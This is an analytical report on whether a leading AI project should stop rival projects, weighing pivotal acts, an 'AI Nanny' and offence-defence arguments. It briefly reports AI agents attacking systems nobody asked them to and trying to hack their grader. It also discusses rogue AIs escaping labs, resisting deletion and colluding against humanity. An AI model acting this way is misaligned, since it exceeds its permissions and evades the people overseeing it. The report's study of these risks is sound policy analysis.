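# Should the leading AI project use its lead to stop rivals from building advanced AI?

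## The question and the terms it needs

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Many researchers fear that one of them will build such a system and fail to control it, and that a single failure could kill everyone, including careful developers. In response, some plans call for whoever first builds a safe system to also keep everyone else from building an unsafe one. In this report, "prevention" means stopping other projects from building advanced AI, whether by treaty, purchase, cyberattack or war. The "leading project" is the company, government or coalition with the most capable AI at the time.

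*Nearcast-based "Deployment Problem" Analysis* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) considers an imaginary AI company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build world-changing AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. It first works on making its systems safe, guards them against theft, and looks for deals or mergers with competitors. If this goes well and Magma comes to trust its AI, the main danger then comes from the other companies, which are some months behind and less careful. Karnofsky calls this danger "inaction risk" because Magma runs it by not intervening.

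Karnofsky first hopes for a mild solution, in which Magma sells its safe systems widely, earns a great deal from them and uses them to build better ones, so that cautious developers stay ahead of reckless ones. If that seems to be failing, he turns to what he calls drastic measures, in which governments suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, if necessary by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. Magma only argues for these measures, alongside an imagined international agency whose advice governments respect. Karnofsky assumes throughout that the company and the agency both mean well and act well, and he admits that this setup is rosy. Without either the agency or the good intentions, it is harder to decide whether Magma should use its months-long lead to stop the others.

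### The terms

An aligned AI reliably does what its developers or overseers intend and has no hidden aims of its own. If asked to test a company's computer defences, it does only that. An incident in the summer of 2026, involving agents from OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shows the opposite. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is also aligned, so an aligned AI is not necessarily good. Magma believes its AI is aligned, based on tests it designed or borrowed from others, but does not know that it is.

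Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system would qualify if it were better than the best specialists at designing vaccines, negotiating treaties, finding flaws in software and most other things. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The US government now also uses the word much more loosely. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), an executive order renamed AI in general "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies.

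An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives as the classic example a feedback loop in software, in which AI finds better ways to train AI and the better-trained AI then finds still better ways. The paper adds two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chips. Even the software loop has a delay, because training a new top model took about three months when the paper was written.

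Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI. It matters in any race because it determines how many copies of an AI researcher a project can run. A rival that stole the leader's software but owned a tenth of its chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies.

A lead is the distance between the leading project and the next one, and people measure it in time or in capability. The same lead in time can be a small or a large lead in capability. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If AI research speeds up until that measure doubles every month, a project six months ahead is 64 times as capable. It is therefore hard to tell what a project with a six-month lead can do to its rivals without knowing how fast the field is moving.

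The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a superiority in technology and other things large enough to achieve complete world domination. This takes more than being stronger than one's opponents. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get its way. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A powerful AI does not automatically give anyone such an advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, observes that copies of one very capable AI might work for many different parties,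 in which case no single party gains the advantage.

A project also does not need to dominate the world to stop rivals from building advanced AI. It might be able to disable every rival data centre for a year but be unable to govern a hostile country.

A singleton, also Bostrom's term, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can block challenges to itself. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) gives as examples a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. A singleton also has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory, but it might stay nearly invisible and enforce only a few background conditions. "Nobody builds dangerous AI" could be one of those conditions, which is why discussions of prevention so often turn into discussions of world government. Prevention and world government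 are still different things. For example, some writers have proposed a pivotal act, one large action taken with powerful AI after which nobody can build an AI that destroys the world, and whoever carried it out could in principle give up the power afterwards.

### Three questions in one

"Should the leader stop its rivals?" contains at least three questions: whether the leader could do it, whether it should plan to from the start, and whether it should go ahead when it gets the chance. People who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

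The first is a question of fact. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up, but he did not recommend doing so. Grace's guide likewise separates whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage from whether it uses that advantage to form a singleton. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not try to dominate the world with them, though it may have had the power to. In the comments under Grace's guide, one reader argues that it could have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities at once. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived this too.

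Planning from the start is a different matter, because a plan has effects long before anyone carries it out. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of an American race for AI dominance tend to bundle together: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country can get there soon enough from where it now stands, and that trying is still its best bet once other countries have reacted. The fourth does not follow from the first three. A rival that sees the plan may start a similar project, try to obstruct the American one, or in the extreme case attack before it is finished. The planner pays these costs even if it never gets the lead it hoped for. (Mateusz is discussing a state that wants its values to prevail, which is a larger aim than prevention, but the point about reactions carries over.)

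A person can answer the question differently for companies and for governments. Amodei (2026), for example, seems to reject the race as a plan for one company but to keep something close to it for democratic governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In the same essay, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and supports American export controls.

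When the moment comes, any harm done by planning is in the past and the facts are clearer. A project that never sought power over anyone might find itself ahead, with a system it trusts and a reckless competitor weeks from finishing. One could think it wrong to have aimed at this position and still think it right to act from it. One could also think it right to aim at the position but wrong to act from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to get so far ahead that China accepts a deal offering non-interference in its affairs and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. Under this plan, the leader seeks the power to stop others but hopes never to use it. However, the offer may work only if China believes the leader would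 act on a refusal, so the third question comes back in another form.

Time pressure and self-interest also matter more at the end. Karnofsky considers whether a developer might deploy an AI that could cause a catastrophe because others are about to deploy something worse. He wants a high bar for that decision, since anyone in that position will be inclined to think the world is better off if they act first. A leading project would have the same inclination when deciding whether its rivals are too dangerous to leave alone.

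### Company, government, coalition

Each of the three questions changes with the actor. A company with the most capable AI in the world still has no army and no legal power over its competitors. It can buy them, make agreements with them or lobby for laws. Breaking into their data centres would be a crime almost anywhere. Even a friendly agreement to slow down can raise legal problems, which is why Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies need government support. A company is also subject to a government, which may have different aims. Grace's guide notes that governments that expect an intelligence explosion may want to monitor the projects or take them over, and it distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it. Someone else may therefore end up carrying out a company's plan for prevention.

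A government can stop rivals on its own soil by passing a law. Foreign rivals are harder to stop, because using force against a foreign state's AI project could start a war. The government is also in an unusual position on the first question. It has soldiers and spies, but a company may own the AI, and government officials may understand it less well than the people who built it.

A coalition of states has more economic weight and a better claim to speak for others, and it may hold more of the compute. Davidson and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion driven by better chips as well as better software would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands along with the United States, because those countries are part of the chip supply chain. But a coalition has to agree on when to act, and each member has to trust whichever one runs the AI. Its members may also answer the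 second question differently, because some may have joined to bargain with China and others to beat it.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

When Karnofsky wrote in 2022, all this was an exercise in imagining the near future. AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and since about the summer of 2026 their growing role in building their successors has sped up the field. The leading American companies are within months of one another. On 12 September the four biggest all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company will slow down alone without some assurance that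 the others will not take advantage. The question has become just as practical for governments. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause and a serious attempt at a deal with China. If China races on regardless, he would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down. That fallback goes some way towards prevention by a government.

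### What a prevention plan has to get right

For the leader to be justified in stopping its rivals, a number of things have to be true together.

1. The danger must be one that defence cannot handle. If careful projects can use their own AI to repel whatever a reckless project lets loose, the world can live with some reckless projects.
2. The lead must be sufficient. What counts is the gap in capability, and it has to last until the work is done.
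3. The AI must be trustworthy. A leader that gives this task to a misaligned system may bring about the disaster it set out to avert.
4. The means must work against all the rivals that matter. Grace's guide warns that large projects may be easy to monitor, while small ones designed for secrecy could be hard to trace.
5. The reactions must be tolerable. A plan that ends in a nuclear war, or in a faster and more careless race, has failed even if the leader's AI performs perfectly.
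6. The winner must show restraint afterwards. Whoever can stop everyone else from building AI can probably stop them from doing a good many other things.
7. Somebody must have the authority to act. Being ahead in a technology does not by itself give a company or a state the right to decide for everyone else.

Splitting a plan into enough steps can make any plan look hopeless. Seven independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely, would all hold only 48 per cent of the time. But these seven conditions are not independent. A coalition with broad authority would probably provoke milder reactions than a company acting alone, and a trustworthy AI might find gentler means than those now known. Some of the conditions are also matters of degree. A leader that declines to act takes a risk too, because it is relying on its rivals to be careful.

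## Why one safe AI might not be enough

In Karnofsky's story, Magma comes to trust its own AI but still has to worry about its rivals. Any leading project, whether a company, a government or a coalition, would have the same problem because there are many other developers. Within months, some of them may have systems as powerful as the leader's is now, and the leader's success with its own AI would not make those systems aligned.

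The argument for prevention adds four premises to this picture:

1. Other projects will reach the same capability.
2. At least one of them will be careless or malicious.
3. A single failure could be fatal everywhere, including in countries that had no part in it.
4. A safe AI elsewhere could not contain the failure once it had begun.

Most people in this debate accept that rivals will catch up and that some will be careless. They disagree mainly about containment.

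### Rivals, carelessness and reach

Spies helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1949, but Bostrom (2019) notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. He then imagines that the bomb had been easy to make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, the American government might have closed every physics department to protect the secret. But the expelled students would have wondered what the secret was until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway.

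A nuclear weapon requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Advanced AI is somewhere between nuclear weapons and a technology anyone could build. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, which limits the number of projects but still leaves more than one.

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect trouble from someone on such a list. The first is that a small fraction of people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. They matter most when a technology is cheap enough for anyone to use. The second is that people who don't want a disaster may still risk one if they fear that a rival will act first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that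 the calculations had instead given a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have gone ahead. Karnofsky's developer, who is tempted to deploy a risky AI before others deploy a worse one, faces much the same choice.

How far the damage from a failure spreads depends on the technology. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities probably escape destruction. But if it is a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably ends within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. People who argue for prevention put misaligned superintelligence in the same class as the germ, because an AI that can copy itself,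 earn money and deceive people could spread beyond the country that built it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably coordinate when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

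This only partly supports a prevention plan. If the hypothesis is true, the world needs policing within states and governance between them that can stop the dangerous act, but a treaty organisation could provide both. Bostrom also says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of such powers, partly because he considers them well known.

### Why containment might fail

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the pivotal act, believes that nobody can win a fight against a superintelligence and that the only defence is to stop anyone from switching on a hostile one. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre sets out two conditions for this to be true. The attacker needs a form of conflict that favours either offence over defence or the cleverer side over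 the better-equipped one. It must also be cheap enough or easy enough to hide that a ban could not prevent it. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second, which is why the world has managed to limit their spread.

Tyre thinks that some form of conflict probably meets both conditions, because the attacker chooses where to fight. Defence may have the advantage in nine areas out of ten, and the attacker will pick the tenth. Even if defence is ahead everywhere when the first very capable AIs appear, the next generation of AIs may invent new weapons a few months later. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) makes the same point under the name "single domain theorem" and adds a legal handicap. A rogue AI can spread to every server it can break into. An aligned AI that works for a company has to obey the law, and may have no right to follow it there. (The aligned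 AI does have some advantages of its own, such as legal money, public credibility and the help of the authorities.)

Attackers have fared worse in history than this reasoning suggests. In his footnotes, Tyre reports a reader's objection that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, yet Germany lost. Tyre is unsure what to make of these cases. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take things from their victims rather than annihilate them, and a hostile AI might not share that restraint.

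Aligned AIs could also be the source of the danger. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first aligned AIs to follow the orders of whoever runs them. As these AIs spread, their owners would face a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. The first owner to order an AI to hide, improve itself, build up robot factories and strike would probably win, and the most ruthless owner is the most likely to give that order. One reader argued that if striking first wins easily, a well-meaning leader could also stop everyone easily, and if stopping everyone is hard, a villain who strikes first could not hold on to the victory. Herd replied that stopping everyone might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and worse people would not. He later accepted that a handful of governments with such AIs might coexist for a while, as the nuclear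 powers have, though not indefinitely.

### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these premises. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose *n* projects run advanced AI for *T* years, and each has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. The chance that all of them get through every year safely is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With ten projects over ten years, that is about 63 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 9.5 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. With a single project over the same ten years, it is about 9.6 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

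Suppose the leader tries to stop the other nine, and the attempt has a chance *q* of ending in catastrophe, for example through a war. If it succeeds, only the leader's own risk remains, so the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*T*. Trying to stop the others improves the odds only if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)^((*n* − 1)*T*), which is about 60 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and 8.6 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent.

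At the higher figure, a leader could justify an attempt to stop its rivals even if the attempt was more likely than not to end in disaster, but at the lower one it would need to be over 91 per cent sure of avoiding disaster. Nobody knows the yearly risk to within a factor of ten, so the number of developers alone cannot settle the question. The leader's own carefulness cannot settle it either, because the leader runs its own risk whether or not it stops the others, and only the rivals' risk affects the break-even point. Ten projects that each ran a yearly risk of just 0.1 per cent for fifty years would have a 39 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so either the risk or the number of risky projects has to keep falling.

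The calculation assumes that prevention works completely and that *n* and *p* stay constant. Its assumptions that failures are independent and that nobody can contain a failure are more questionable. AI companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems may share flaws. In the extreme case, all ten would fail in the same year or not at all. The total risk would then be 9.6 per cent, the same as for a single project, and stopping the other nine would not reduce it.

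### The case for defence without prevention

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but not his conclusion that somebody must carry out one decisive act. He argues that aligned AIs can greatly reduce the total risk through several effects, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, which gives the next developer better methods to copy. They can demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up the "free energy" (roughly, the easily taken resources) that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth, for example by securing badly protected computers, using idle chips and taking open business opportunities.

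Christiano's case depends on AI improving gradually. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can design superweapons arriving in a world much like today's. Christiano thinks slightly weaker systems will come first, and will already have either killed people in more mundane ways or transformed research, including safety research. If progress is gradual in this way, a rogue AI would face opponents almost as capable as itself. He agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm somewhere.

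Some of the disagreement may be about wording. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replaces the single act with an "AI defense system", whose form need not be settled yet. Such a system would still need an aligned AI that is strong enough to protect people from unaligned ones, not merely harmless itself.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has the most developed plan for defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, without giving central authorities more power or assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His *My response to AI 2027* applies the idea to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He would rather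 "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". The defences would not have to be perfect, because an attacker that expected even a partial failure might not attack. But a world that relies on one dominant AI has no countermeasures left if that AI is misaligned.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He also fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned leader would lose, and he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson answered that six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure. Lukas Finnveden raised the possibility that several misaligned superintelligences would join forces against humanity and divide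 the spoils, in which case having many AIs would not protect people.

Kokotajlo fears a leader whose AI is misaligned. A prevention plan assumes instead that the leader's AI is aligned and the reckless projects are behind. The six months then help the defender, and Kokotajlo writes that it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones are not. A lead long enough to shut down every rival may well be long enough to contain a rival's failure, at least where the cleverer side tends to win. The case for prevention is stronger where a cleverer defender can still lose because the weapon is cheap and the protection against it takes years to install.

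### How containment changes the sum

Let *c* be the chance that others contain a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. Each project's yearly risk of catastrophe then falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). The table uses the earlier example of ten projects, ten years and a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure. The last two columns give the highest risk of catastrophe that attempting prevention could carry and still be worthwhile.

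| Chance of containing a failure | Total risk with ten projects | Limit if others can still contain the leader's AI | Limit if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 39% | 36% | 33% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 8.6% | none |

The last column follows from Buterin's warning about a single dominant AI. If the leader stops every rival, no other AI is left to contain the leader's failures. At a 90 per cent chance of containment, ten projects that can check one another are about as safe as one project that nobody can check, so stopping the rivals gains nothing even if the attempt itself is perfectly safe. For *n* projects, the chance of containment at which this happens is about 1 − 1/*n*. With three projects, it is about two in three.

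These figures are also illustrative, and they treat every failure as equally easy to contain. An attacker who can choose the field will choose the one where containment is least likely, so the weakest field matters more than the average. Shared flaws also make containment less likely, because the AIs that should contain a failure may be failing in the same way.

### Software

Software offers the best evidence, because AI has been finding flaws in it on a large scale since April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model. Buterin expects defence to win in the end, because developers will use AI to find bugs in their code before releasing it. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs.

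So far, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders by finding software flaws and reporting them to maintainers, has produced far more findings than fixes. In early September, Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. By 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the totals were 37,966 and 217, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

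The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. In September, Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 of the findings to maintainers, so most of the backlog had not reached anyone who could fix it. Some reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Large companies can move faster than volunteers. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. They also suggest that the rush to patch may have caused some of November's outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations.

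Containment depends less on how many flaws exist than on how many an attacker can use. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks that used two of them. That is reassuring about today's attackers, but a superintelligent one might use many more. Fixing flaws is slow partly because people have to check each report, test the patch and install it on machines that cannot easily stop running. An aligned AI that finds every flaw first can still lose to an attacker if its patches aren't installed in time. Buterin's prediction may hold for new code long before it holds for the old code that hospitals and power stations run on.

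### War

How much of a threat a rogue AI would pose in a war depends heavily on whether intelligence or equipment counts for more. Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one cleverer than the other. Nobody knows how many extra drones the less clever one would need to win. If equipment counts for more, a rogue AI in one project starts out very weak against governments and companies that own most of the factories, weapons and compute. It would have to build up strength over months or years, which would give the defenders time to notice.

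Countries have defended themselves against nuclear weapons mostly by threatening to retaliate. Bostrom writes that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had built forces that could survive a first strike, with missile submarines the most secure part. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. An AI that could track submarines might make striking first tempting again, even if it were perfectly aligned and had been built to defend its country.

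Threats of retaliation also deter some opponents more than others. Buterin's hope that a partial failure would deter an attacker applies to an AI that already has power it could lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an AI that expects its developers to delete it. Such an AI may prefer a slim chance of success to certain defeat. A threat that restrains a government, or an AI working for one, might therefore not restrain an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory.

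### Disease

Defence looks weakest in biology. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates the current balance there as strongly in favour of offence, though the rating is speculative. Buterin proposes combining several protections. He guesses that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediately telling infected people to isolate could cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut the spread by a factor of 18.

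Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so a cut that large would just about stop even measles. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would not stop it. The three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes they do not overlap and almost everyone has the equipment. Buterin also admits that his biological argument does not cover "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which natural immune systems might fail to recognise.

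The bigger difficulty is time, because an attacker needs only one release, while the defenders have to refit much of the world's buildings. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install some filters and lamps. AIs may be capable of that, but people would first have to decide to install them. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

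Buterin allows for the possibility that the filters won't arrive in time. If holding people legally liable for the harm their AI does proves too weak a safeguard, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The cut would apply to every large AI project, including the leader's.

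## What the leader has been asked to do

Buterin's emergency brake would stop every large AI project, including the leading one. Most plans for prevention exempt whoever does the stopping. They differ on who that should be, whom it should act against, what it may do to them and when it should stop. The early plans, written when advanced AI seemed decades away, leave most of the task to the AI. The plans that have drawn the most attention since 2024 assign it to the United States or to an alliance of democracies.

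### An AI that acts on humanity's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what the team that builds the first superintelligence should have its AI do. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that hoped to be that team, so the leading project in his plan is a group of programmers with some donors and no government backing.

He starts from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B. The AI would work out the volition of all humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. Agreement here is not a head count, since a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent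 of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. (Yudkowsky was already revising these rules as he published them, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea the next year.)

Yudkowsky never spells out a step in which the AI stops other projects, but the situation he describes more or less requires one. As computing power gets cheaper, it gets easier to build a self-improving AI without a safe goal. He most fears well-meaning researchers with venture capital, because they are far more likely than terrorists to build one first. When a correspondent described the plan as removing humanity's ability to destroy itself, Yudkowsky did not object, and replied that it would give people "a breathing space to grow up". His rules also require less agreement for the AI to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer the world into one, and shutting down a reckless project is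 a way of ruling out futures.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers call the attempt off, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He would not let them adjust the AI until they like the result, because that would amount to taking over the world. He would not even write in a bill of rights, since he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. Once the AI is running, it can rewrite itself, hand over to something else or shut down if humanity's extrapolated wishes call for that, and prevention lasts until then.

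By 2022 Yudkowsky thought this sort of AI was far too hard to get right on the first attempt, and he had turned to plans that require the AI to do much less.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something more modest but much more openly coercive. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a vast number of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check, including synthetic biology, nanotechnology and rival AI, for up to 200 years while people worked out how to build something better. It would then cede control to a more intelligent AI.

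He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that as it continues, people need less and less money and intelligence to do great damage. He also claims that human institutions are losing the ability to monitor these dangers, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world. His moral premise is that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny must be temporary.

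The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which others dispute. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully "friendly" superintelligence. If they are right, the leader gains little by building a Nanny instead. Goertzel, responding to a similar objection, says the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and that the Nanny avoids it by not rewriting itself much. That helps keep its goals stable, but it does not help if the programmers gave the Nanny the wrong goals to begin with, a problem he admits has no perfect solution.

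Two of the Nanny's goals could also conflict. It must prevent technologies that would threaten its work, and it must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Goertzel does not rank the two goals, so it is unclear whether the Nanny would block a new AI that it judged dangerous but most people wanted.

He thinks either one party could install the Nanny without anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments could do it by cooperating more closely than they do today. He prefers an open and international process, partly because outsiders who suspected the developers of keeping a secret override might capture and torture them for the password. He says only "Oops" about the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch.

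If the hard problems remain when the Nanny's 200 years run out, Goertzel suggests launching it again for another couple of centuries. In the abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he allows for a Nanny that holds back superhuman AI for ever, which is hard to reconcile with his own premise that permanent restraint is undesirable.

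### A machine that only watches

Sam Altman suggested a far more passive machine in the year he co-founded OpenAI. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wanted the American government and all others to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. Among other things, they would require the first such machine to do no harm to humanity, to detect other superhuman machines under development but take no action beyond detecting them, and to have no other effect on the world. He added that nobody knew how to build any of this. (Amodei read drafts of the posts, and Altman singled him out for thanks.)

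Under this plan, the AI raises the alarm and people decide what to do about it. Altman does not say who would respond, but the obvious candidate is the new government agency he wanted to observe AI companies. Leaving the response to people removes the most frightening part of the Nanny, since the AI never attacks anyone. But prevention then works only as fast as governments do. If a rival project needs three weeks to become unstoppable and the agency needs three months to get a decision, even a perfect detector would not stop the project.

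Altman's requirement also creates a commercial problem. A machine that is allowed only to watch for others like it cannot cure diseases, write software or earn money, and a company that had spent billions building it would want to use it for something else. The requirement therefore only makes sense as a law that binds every developer, or as a condition on a machine that a government pays for.

### The pivotal act

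The term "pivotal act" comes from the researchers around Yudkowsky, who define it more broadly than most people who use it. The reference entry at LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, so that an act counts only if it fundamentally changes the situation by itself. Under a looser definition, somebody seeking a grant could argue that a paper on lorry drivers helps to avert an AI arms race, because self-driving lorries cause unemployment and unemployment makes countries more hostile to one another.

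A pivotal act in this sense does not have to stop anyone. In one example from the LessWrong entry, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each calendar day would give each researcher about 27 years of working time, and a six-month lead would give each 5,000 years. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would work much faster than any rival. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Fast copies of researchers might raise the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent, while prevention is more like a joker that stops anyone from drawing an ace.

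Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act, meaning one that would stop anyone else from building unaligned AI, is to melt every GPU (graphics processing unit) in the world. Most advanced AI is trained and run on these chips. An aligned AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs. The leading project is whoever has that AI, and the act is aimed at every other developer on Earth. Taken literally, it would destroy the leader's own chips too.

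He does not recommend it. The machines would have to find their targets in a complicated, open world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example partly because it shows, with slight overstatement, roughly how powerful an AI the task needs. He also uses it because people are often outraged by the idea of melting GPUs, and he can truthfully answer that he does not plan to do it. In his view, every act known to be strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will accept in political debate. He has a different act in mind, which he has not named. He thinks an AI would be easier to align for that act, but that it would be just as unacceptable politically.

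One reader doubted that this had ever reassured anyone, since the real plan is supposed to be about as extreme. Another was reassured because it marked the discussion as theoretical. Either way, it leaves outsiders unable to judge the act Yudkowsky actually favours.

The example also leaves open when prevention ends. Chip factories would survive and could make new GPUs. If the microscopic machines stopped working, the pause would last only until the GPUs were replaced. If they kept working, the single act would become a permanent enforcement system, and somebody would have to decide when to switch it off. The usual hope is that people would use the pause to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky holds that no act weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to work. The researcher Andrew Critch objects that merely planning such acts makes other developers more dangerous.

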